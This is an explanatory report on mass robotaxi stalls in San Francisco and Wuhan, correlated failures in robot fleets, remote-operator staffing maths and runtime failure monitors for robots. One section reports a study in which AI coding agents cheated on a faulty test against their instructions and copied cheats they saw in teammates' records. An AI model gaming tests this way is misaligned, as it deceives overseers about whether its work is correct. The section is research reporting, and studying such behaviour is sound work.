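| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and steps up efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

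The worst period for the city came after Waymo suspended service. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but it doesn't free a car already waiting for an answer. A car returning to a depot may also meet more traffic lights that are out. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out. By then, tow truck operators had spent hours removing its cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

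### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point. Waymo counted 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes that, under the regulator's definition, the cars couldn't end without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on autonomously. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo later counted 62 of these retrievals, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

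The same KQED article mistakenly describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". The figure counts stops, so a car that stopped at three junctions adds three to it. No more than 829 cars can have been involved, an average of 1.9 long stops each, and the number could be well below 829 if some cars stopped many times.

Not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, either. Waymo says the total may also include cars caught in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The total is still very high compared with the summer of 2026, when Waymo had a larger fleet and its staff helped stopped cars about 1,760 times a day across all of California, a count that may include shorter stops. On 20 December, there were almost as many stops in a third of one city in 11 hours.

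The 96% figure is limited too, because it measures how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a lane for three minutes and one that blocked it for half an hour both count as resolved if they eventually drove away. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of cars standing still, and the true total could be several times that.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that Saturday. This is good evidence that the four-way-stop rule worked in most cases. But a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing safely may also count as a success, so the number doesn't show how many crossings went smoothly.

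### The hotline

Waymo's telephone hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews fell behind, as did its remote agents. Between about three and eight o'clock, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

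Reaching Waymo didn't guarantee that the car would move, either. At 5:28, city staff first asked the company to remove the car blocking the ambulance. At 5:55, they called again to ask when its field team would arrive. A stopped car could therefore wait for an agent, then for someone to answer the hotline, and then for a crew to drive through the city's traffic jams.

The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. City officials think they missed many more incidents because staff were too busy to write reports. The city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency crews had to move Waymo cars themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

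Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. The size of the blackout may have been new to Waymo, as the company says, but there had been trouble with its hotline before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

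### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that a "concentrated spike" in them created the backlog. The requests ordinarily delayed cars by a few seconds, but the backlog left cars stopped in junctions for minutes.

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces how often they send requests about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in such requests now sets off an internal alert so staff can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company had also improved staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added. He also wouldn't commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, though the fire and emergency departments had both recommended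 it.

Reducing the number of questions is probably the most useful of these changes, because it removes the cause of the backlog without requiring people to work faster. But this change is specific to blackouts. After an earthquake, damaged roads, rubble and crowds would prompt different questions from the cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't handle so many requests at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

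How much earlier that would have been depends on whose record you use. By Waymo's account, the surge began at about five, and the company suspended service 55 minutes later. But firefighters had moved one of its cars at 2:20, and dispatchers had been calling since about three. A single blocked fire crew wouldn't have justified stopping the whole service, but two hours of calls from emergency dispatchers should at least have prompted someone to look. The new alert wouldn't detect those calls, because it counts requests from cars.

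Missy Cummings, who ran the four-drone experiment with Mitchell and later advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The city made a similar request to the CPUC, asking that each company write an emergency plan suited to its fleet's size, consult local agencies about it and test it with them in exercises.

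More staff might not have been enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Suppose five cars are queuing at a dark junction, and an agent answers the third one first. It still can't move, because the car at the front is also waiting for an answer. Answering the front car first would clear a path for the others, but the agent would need software that can identify which cars are in each other's way. Smith suspects that the industry's systems treat every car as independent and are poor at sorting requests when there are more than people can handle. He labels this as speculation, and Waymo hasn't described how it ordered its queue that night.

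Smith has also argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that a waiting car can't meet it merely by stopping in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop.

### What Waymo hasn't disclosed

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to give the number of stopped cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it chose to publish the figures above. The regulator had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo did not say in its filing.

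The company also hasn't published:

- how many different cars stopped, and where
- how many requests the cars sent, and how long they waited for answers
- how many agents were on duty that evening

Waymo sends the CPUC detailed reports on stops but claims they are confidential, so San Francisco can't see them. The city wants the data for planning, for example to find out whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on evacuation routes.

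Without knowing the waiting times and the number of agents, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of agents. Smith also speculated that the power cut might have knocked out the wireless links between the cars and the agents. A complete loss of those links doesn't fit Waymo's account of a backlog, but if some requests or answers were slow to get through, extra agents would have helped less than that account suggests.

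### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on a Tuesday that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road. A traffic officer later said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had hundreds of cars in the city, so the outage may not have stopped all of them. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

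Passengers could open the doors, but many didn't want to step out into fast traffic. Local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered when he called customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

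Among other passengers, one reached a person within seconds of pressing the emergency button and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

### Did the cloud fail?

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding on the Wuhan stall and said that the investigation was continuing. On 2 April a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results. As of late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still hadn't explained it in early September.

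Some reports nevertheless present a failure of Baidu's cloud servers as fact. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a news item about the return of the service, does so without giving a source. FintecDaily calls the event a large-scale cloud failure but notes in the same sentence that Baidu hasn't revealed what went wrong.

The best evidence for some kind of communication fault is what Apollo Go told two passengers inside their cars. Lu heard the message about a network issue, and a customer service agent told the other passenger that there was a network fault. Neither explanation was the result of an investigation, and "network" could mean Baidu's servers, a mobile operator or the link between them.

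Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thinks a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers is a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. But if all the cars run the same software, a bug in it could also have stopped them together. Lu's account fits Zhu's theory somewhat better, since his car could still drive once the emergency system responded, but it covers only one car. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who leave both possibilities open and suggest that either fault could have triggered a "safe stop" in each car.

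### China's freeze on permits

The official response extended beyond Baidu. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The authorities also told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan remained suspended.

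The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to a rival, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by August passengers could book them in a few outlying districts. FintecDaily found that in one of those districts the app accepted orders but no car came for a long time.

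The freeze also held back companies whose cars hadn't stopped. That makes more sense if the fault lay in a practice common across the industry, such as relying on a constant link to a control centre or letting cars halt in traffic, than if Baidu alone had made a mistake. While the findings are secret, other companies can't check whether they have the same weakness.

### Two kinds of stoppage

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
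|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A power cut darkened traffic lights | A suspected failure in Baidu's system |
| Scale | Up to 829 cars, with 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | At least 100 cars |
| Why cars stayed where they were | Many were waiting for a person's answer | Unknown |
| Return of service | The next day, in most areas | After about four months, in some districts |
| Public explanation | Yes, but without waiting times or staffing | None by early September 2026 |

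In San Francisco, the cause of the stall was outside the fleet. The cars still worked, and most of them drove on once a person answered their questions or the traffic cleared. Waymo can make another stall less likely by reducing the number of questions its cars send or by adding people to answer them.

In Wuhan, something the cars shared seems to have failed. If it was the link to Baidu's servers, extra remote agents would not have helped, because they would have needed the same link to reach the cars. Cars that could leave the traffic lane without outside help would have helped, as would enough people on the ground to collect those that could not.

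If poor connectivity also slowed Waymo's answers, the two cases are more alike than this comparison suggests. In both cases, people also struggled to reach the company when the cars stopped, a failure that has little to do with AI. This happened to passengers in Wuhan and emergency dispatchers in San Francisco. A 2024 California law addresses part of this problem by requiring companies, since July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

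### Stoppages since then

Smaller groups of Waymo cars have got stuck in San Francisco since. On 4 July 2026, dozens of them sat in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion. A human driver would have been stuck in the same jam. But a car that runs out of charge obstructs the traffic behind it, and cars that have waited in the same jam can run low at about the same time.

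On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis couldn't get through and caused traffic jams. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, and it paused service at around 11 am. That looks like a better response than the one in December 2025, but forecasters had warned Waymo about the storm, and a substation fire comes without warning.

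Two days later, news came that Waymo had withdrawn its whole fleet from freeways throughout the United States. According to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026), the cars had been struggling with construction zones and emergency vehicles, though no mass stall forced the withdrawal.

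## Why do robots that share a model need help at the same time?

A power cut in San Francisco and a suspected system failure in Wuhan each left many robotaxis needing help at once. Sharing a model is one reason this can happen, but some other causes would affect even a fleet in which every robot ran different software.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, but this alone doesn't make them fail at the same moment. If every car in a fleet misreads a school bus's flashing lights, each car makes the error only when it meets a bus. The errors cluster because school buses all run at about eight in the morning.

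A faulty update can make robots fail at the same time. Suppose an update makes packing arms drop shiny boxes. If most boxes are shiny, arms all over the warehouse will start calling for help the day they install the update, even though their work hasn't changed.

Robots can also need help at the same time without the model making a mistake. They may rely on the same servers or network link, and robots in the same place face the same storms, power cuts and rush hours. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) shows that the number of remote supervisors Los Angeles County would need rises sharply in the afternoon because of ordinary traffic. One robot can also cause another to need help, as when a stopped car blocks the one behind it.

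| Cause | When requests bunch together | Would a fleet with varied models suffer too? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Many robots meet the same difficulty at about the same time | Probably less, but different models share many mistakes |
| Same update | Many robots install a faulty release together | Only the robots that run that model |
| Shared servers or network | The servers or the link fail | Yes |
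| Shared environment | A storm, power cut or rush hour begins | Yes, though some models may cope better |
| Influence between robots | One robot's trouble or bad example reaches others | Yes, though models may differ in how easily they follow |

Several of these causes combined in San Francisco when traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars all tended to request confirmation before crossing, and they sometimes blocked one another. A fleet with varied models would have faced the same dark lights, but some of its cars might have crossed without requesting confirmation.

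### Why a large pool needs only a small reserve

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each needs a minute of help about every 100 minutes. On average, ten need help at any moment. The company assigns 50 robots to each of its 20 operators. Each operator is busy half the time, so by the simple queue model the average wait is one minute.

If any free operator can instead take the next request, a robot has to wait only when all 20 operators are busy. The chance of that is 0.4% according to Erlang C, a formula that call centres use to plan staffing, and the average wait falls to about 0.02 seconds. Each operator is still busy half the time. Pooling the operators shortens waits because one group of robots is usually quiet while another is busy.

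When requests are independent, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. A common staffing rule therefore adds reserve staff equal to about twice that square root, so that only roughly 3% of requests have to wait.

| Robots | Average number needing help | Operators | Reserve, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | 20% |
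| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,064 | 6% |

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes five minutes of help for every 397 hours of driving, based on how often Waymo's test cars dropped out of automated driving in 2018. The estimate now looks optimistic, since California's data suggest that Waymo's staff help a stopped car about once every ten hours of driving.

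The paper then considers an emergency in which 147,000 cars need help at the same time. Even if all 19,072 operators were working, answering every car would take nearly eight rounds of five-minute calls, or almost 40 minutes.

### What a small correlation does

The square-root rule fails when robots tend to need help together. Let *n* be the number of robots, *p* the chance that a given robot needs help at a given moment, and *r* the correlation between any two robots. If *r* is 0, one robot's trouble gives no information about another's. If *r* is 1, either all the robots need help or none do. The variance of the number needing help is:

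variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each robot adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance on its own, plus *r* times that amount for each of the *n* − 1 other robots. Even a small *r* matters in a large fleet because each robot is paired with many others.

For 1,000 robots with *p* = 0.01, the average number needing help is 10. If the robots are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3. With a correlation of only *r* = 0.05, the variance is about 504 and the standard deviation about 22. At that correlation, when one robot needs help, the chance that any other given robot also needs it is about 6% instead of 1%.

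| Robots | Average number needing help | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 22.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 223 |

When the independent fleet grows from 100 robots to 10,000, the standard deviation of the number needing help falls from about 100% of the average to 10%. In the correlated fleet, it stays above 220% of the average however many robots the company adds. The share of robots needing help varies as much in a correlated fleet of 1,000 as in an independent fleet of 20.

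A team of 20 operators can easily handle the independent fleet, because more than 20 robots need help at once only about 0.15% of the time. For the correlated fleet, the frequency of such overloads also depends on how the bad moments are distributed, which the variance doesn't determine. Suppose the risk for the whole fleet varies over time, perhaps with the weather, and follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain probability. Then more than 20 robots need help about 15% of the time, and more than 100 need it about 1.3% of the time. Nearly half the time, no robot needs help.

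Adding two standard deviations to the average gives a team of 55, which would still be too small about 5% of the time. The company would pay nearly three times as many people, who would have nothing to do for almost half their shift.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long faced a similar problem with backup equipment. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts should both fail only once in a million, but a single flood or design error can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, one of the oldest ways to calculate its likelihood, divides a component's total failure probability *Q* into two parts:

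- shared failures = *βQ*
- independent failures = (1 − *β*)*Q*

A shared failure disables every component in the group. If each pump's failure probability *Q* is one in 1,000 and the shared fraction of failures *β* is 0.1, the probability of a shared failure is one in 10,000. Both pumps therefore fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

For the fleet of 1,000 robots, with *Q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, this again gives a standard deviation of about 22, but the risk is quite different from that of the fleet whose risk drifts. More than 20 robots need help only about 0.13% of the time, no more often than in the independent fleet. But for over a third of that time, or about four hours a year, all 1,000 robots need help at once. If each needs a minute, 20 operators will take 50 minutes to help them all.

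A manager might watch this fleet for a month, see no shared failure, and reasonably conclude that 20 operators were enough. With the drifting fleet, the manager would see the problem within days.

Spare robots don't protect against shared failures. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes this point about robots that would service computers in orbit. If spares make enough robots available 99.95% of the time, a 0.1% chance of a failure that affects them all lowers that to 99.85%. Even with unlimited spares, availability couldn't exceed 99.9%. The paper therefore calls for independent power, separate recovery software and mechanical parts that work without either.

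#### How large is beta?

For machinery, engineers can estimate the shared part of failures from decades of records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer method that US nuclear regulators mostly use, which counts how many failure events involve one component, two, three or more. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events disable both pumps, rising to about 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

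Software is likely to have a much larger *β*, because copies of a program contain the same defects. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) treats a software failure as requiring both a hidden defect and a trigger, the conditions that activate it. Its scoring system allows *β* to reach 0.3 for hardware and 0.999 for software. The system gives the most weight, in equal amounts, to whether the programs differ and whether their inputs differ.

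The method was tried on a reactor shutdown system in which eight processors run identical software. The processors work in four pairs, and each pair shares its own set of sensors. The method gave a software *β* of 0.43 for all eight processors and 0.57 for a single pair. The corresponding hardware figures were 0.045 and 0.12.

Robots with the same weights resemble the eight processors because they share software but get different input, in their case from their cameras. The different input should make them less likely to fail together, until something like a blackout gives them all the same kind of input. But Shorthill and colleagues got their figures by scoring the design, because there were too few recorded software failures to measure. The nuclear industry still lacks a measured *β* for software. Ma and colleagues report that the US regulator asked in 2024 for a study of whether operating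 records could be used to measure it, and that the work isn't finished.

They also distinguish copies that fail together from a single digital system whose failure disables everything connected to it. They advise including the second kind of dependence directly in the plant model instead of folding it into a factor such as *β*. For a robot fleet, a planner or cloud server that every robot relies on would be a separate item in the model, with its own chance of failing.

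### When requests arrive in batches

The calculations so far describe how many robots need help at a given moment, but staffing also depends on how requests arrive. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates how many people a remote support centre needs when requests arrive in batches.

The batches of jobs come mainly from single cars. When a car predicts trouble ahead, it sends its situation to the centre, where software simulates many possible futures and gives each to a different operator. One car might therefore create hundreds of short jobs. But the mathematics requires only that jobs arrive together, so it also applies to 100 robots calling for help at the same instant.

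Suppose batches of *k* requests arrive at random, an average of *λ* times a minute, and each request takes a minute on average. If there are enough operators to start every request immediately, the average number of requests in progress is *kλ* and the variance is *k*(*k* + 1)*λ*/2. The fleets below all send an average of ten requests a minute.

| Requests in each batch | Average time between batches | Average number in progress | Standard deviation |
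|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 10 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 10 | 22.5 |

A correlation of 0.05 in the fleet of 1,000 robots therefore causes as much variation as requests that arrive 100 at a time.

A manager who looked only at the average would hire 17 people for each of these fleets. With batches of 100, those 17 would be idle for several minutes and then take about six minutes to clear the queue. Daw and colleagues show that treating batches as just a higher rate of single requests always leads to understaffing.

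A support centre needs twice as many operators if each batch of help requests doubles in size, but less than twice as many if batches of the same size arrive twice as often. In projections for ordinary traffic, drivers in the Los Angeles area cover 2.1 times as many miles as drivers in the Minneapolis area, but the support centre needs only 1.8 times as many operators. A fleet can therefore grow with fewer operators per robot if it sends more batches of the same size. This saving disappears if growth adds robots to each batch, as it would when one fault affects them all.

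The model assumes that batches arrive independently, but delays can create further requests. If each stopped car blocks others and causes 0.5 more requests on average, ten initial requests become 20, because the extra requests cause more in turn. If each request causes 0.9 more, ten become 100. The longer a car waits, the more cars it is likely to block, so slow answers increase the number of further requests each one causes. Smith warns that a poor system for sorting requests could produce "spiraling delays" worse than a shortage of staff alone would cause.

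### Do different models make different mistakes?

If robots need help at the same time because they share weights, a company could run several models in its fleet. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail in different situations. The largest studies of this question concern language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models from a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In a second set, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

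Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the same is true of robots, a company that buys the two best models available may get less variety than it expects.

These percentages aren't values of *r*, however. They describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, whereas a support centre needs to know how often both go wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that directly. They tested 15 models on true and false claims and counted how often two of them accepted the same false claim:

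shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which plays the same role as *r* in the fleet formula. With probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

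Suppose both models have an error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of false claims. With the correlations above, both are wrong on 4.2% if they come from the same family and 3.3% if they come from different families. Mixing families therefore removes less than a quarter of the shared errors and leaves more than three times as many as there would be if errors were independent.

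In the actual tests, most of the benefit of using models from different families disappeared. With one type of probe, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing a more accurate model mattered more than choosing one from a different family.

All of this concerns text, where every language model answers exactly the same questions. Two robots rarely see exactly the same scene, so correlations between robots are probably lower in ordinary work. They could approach the levels seen in text when something puts many robots in the same situation.

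### What real robots show

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies (programs that turn camera images into movements) on the same human demonstrations. They tested each policy 20 times on each task using an inexpensive robot arm, for a total of 320 trials. The table gives the policies' success rates.

| Policy | Move a pen | Sort by colour | Pack snacks | Put a pen in a holder |
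|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% |

All four policies could usually move a pen but nearly always failed to sort by colour. If two robots get the same task, chosen at random from the four tasks, the success rates imply an average correlation of about 0.4 between their failures, whether the robots run the same policy or different ones. Mixing these policies would therefore hardly have reduced the number of robots needing help at the same time.

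Yu and Qiu chose tasks that test different abilities, which makes the estimated correlation higher than it would be among similar jobs. We also can't tell from the rates whether copies of one policy fail on the same arrangement of objects, though I expect they do so more often than different policies.

The policies did fail in different ways. ACT lost track of what had happened in 98% of its failed trials, for example by carrying on after it had missed an object, while π0.5 did so in 46% of its failed trials. A mixed fleet might therefore struggle with the same jobs but give operators a wider range of problems.

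Faults tended to start close together in the training run of 96 physical robots logged in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The log lists 30 faults, which form 19 events when faults that began within two minutes of each other are grouped. Independent faults spread evenly over the working day would probably have formed about 26. In one event, a host computer ran out of memory, and robots 44 to 47 stopped and didn't return before the run ended. After a typical event, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as before, and never less than 88%.

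This is evidence of clustering, but it comes from one day, and the cause in that example was shared computing equipment. The log doesn't show whether the shared weights made robots fail together.

Nobody appears to have published a measured *r* or *β* for requests from a working robot fleet. There also seems to be no trial comparing a fleet that runs one model with a fleet that runs several on the same work. The correlation of 0.05 in the calculations above is an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower on a normal day and much higher during a blackout. Robotaxi companies could estimate it from records they already keep by comparing the time of each request with the car's location and software version.

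### Can robots pick up bad behaviour from one another?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading AI models. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct programs failed. The agent could report the problem, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

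In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, and they behaved differently because of what they had read.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it.

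Vaid also planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could arise because agents in the same network worked on the same problem, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. But in a separate test, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no record to read, so the example mattered. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

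Using a variety of models could help. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw one, so a team that included it would have had some members that didn't copy the cheat. That may not hold for other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did.

The experiments involved only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. No comparable experiment seems to exist for physical robots. Robots that share notes, task histories or a common memory could influence one another this way, but robots that run separate copies and exchange no messages couldn't, because they have no record to read.

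Training can also give every robot the same fault. The 96-robot fleet learned from attempts that people had marked as successful. If, for example, a robot had closed a phone box without the charger inside and an operator had mistakenly marked the attempt as successful, the software could have trained the model on that attempt and sent the updated model to every robot. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. For a packing robot, that might mean opening a sample of the boxes before adding the robot's recordings to the training data.

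## Can software watch the robots and call a person only when needed?

Checking a sample of finished phone boxes can keep a bad recording out of the training data, but by then the robot has made its mistake. To help while the robot is still packing, an operator has to know that something is going wrong. Having people watch every robot would take too many of them. At five to seven robots per person, the best range in Coventry University's simulation, a fleet of 1,000 would need between 143 and 200 people on duty.

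A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot at work and raises an alert when the robot seems to be failing. Monitoring a conventional factory arm is fairly easy because the arm follows a programmed path, and software can detect when it strays. A learned policy works out its movements as it goes, so there is no correct path to compare them with, and researchers have had to find other signs of failure.

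### Four signs of trouble

One sign that a robot may need help is an unfamiliar scene. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to turn camera images and robot positions from those runs into random noise of a typical size. If a new scene comes out as noise of an unusual size, it probably differs from anything in the successful runs. Engineers don't have to collect examples of failure, which helps because a robot can fail in more ways than anyone could list. But an unfamiliar scene isn't always a problem, since a robot may still pack boxes well under a new lamp.

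Another sign is that a robot keeps changing its plan. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If one plan takes the arm to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right, the arm may hit the obstacle. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) measures how much successive plans differ.

Signs of failure also appear inside the policy's network. *SAFE* (2025) examined the numbers that vision-language-action models compute on the way from images to movements. When a robot was failing, these numbers tended to fall in the same region, whatever the task. A small additional network, trained on both successful and failed runs, can use them to compute a failure score at every step. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) needs only successful demonstrations. It uses the same kind of numbers to estimate the robot's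 progress through its task, and treats falling behind as a sign of likely failure.

Finally, a second AI model can judge the robot's progress from video. In Agia's version, the model receives the images so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing. This is slow, but it can catch a robot that is smoothly and consistently doing the wrong thing.

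### How to set an alarm threshold

Each of these methods produces a score or a verdict, and someone has to decide how bad a score must be to trigger an alert. Agia's check on changing plans, called STAC, is an example. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements ahead and carries out eight before planning again. The last eight movements of the old plan then cover the same period as the first eight of the new one.

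1. Each time the robot plans, the software generates many possible plans instead of one. Two sensible plans can differ by chance, so comparing single plans would be misleading.
2. The software compares the old and new sets of plans over the period they share and calculates a distance, *D*, between them. If the two sets are spread in the same way, *D* is close to zero.
3. It adds up the distances since the task began. The running total can reveal a robot that jitters slightly all the time, even if no single change of plan looks alarming.
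4. Before using the monitor, engineers record the final total for a set of successful runs. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, *δ*, and set the threshold at the level that a share 1 − *δ* of those totals stay below. If *δ* is 5%, about 95 of 100 past runs fall below the threshold.
5. During a new task, the monitor raises an alert as soon as the running total passes the threshold.

This guarantees statistically that if a new run succeeds, the chance of a false alarm at any point during it is at most *δ*. A new successful run is like one more draw from the same collection, so its total is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and has only a 5% chance of being among the highest 5%.

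The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of past runs. With *n* runs, even a threshold set at the highest recorded total leaves a 1 in *n* + 1 chance that the next successful run will exceed it. That chance is about 9% with ten runs, and lowering it to 5% takes at least 19. Agia used 50 runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot.

The guarantee also depends on the new run coming from the same conditions as the old ones. A different box, different lighting or a new version of the policy can break that assumption. The guarantee covers only successful runs, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. Agia notes that ensuring this would also require failed runs for calibration.

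Later methods mostly keep this approach but let the threshold change during the task, since a score that is normal while a robot grips an object might be worrying while it waits. *SAFE* and the method from Xu and colleagues both do this. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a changing threshold, also set from successful runs, to find the moment when a failure begins.

### How many failures do monitors catch?

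Agia combined STAC with a video judge, the AI model GPT-4o, in a system called Sentinel. In the test on a real robot, the robot tried to push a chair under a table, succeeding in ten runs and failing in ten. STAC caught eight of the failures and the video judge caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

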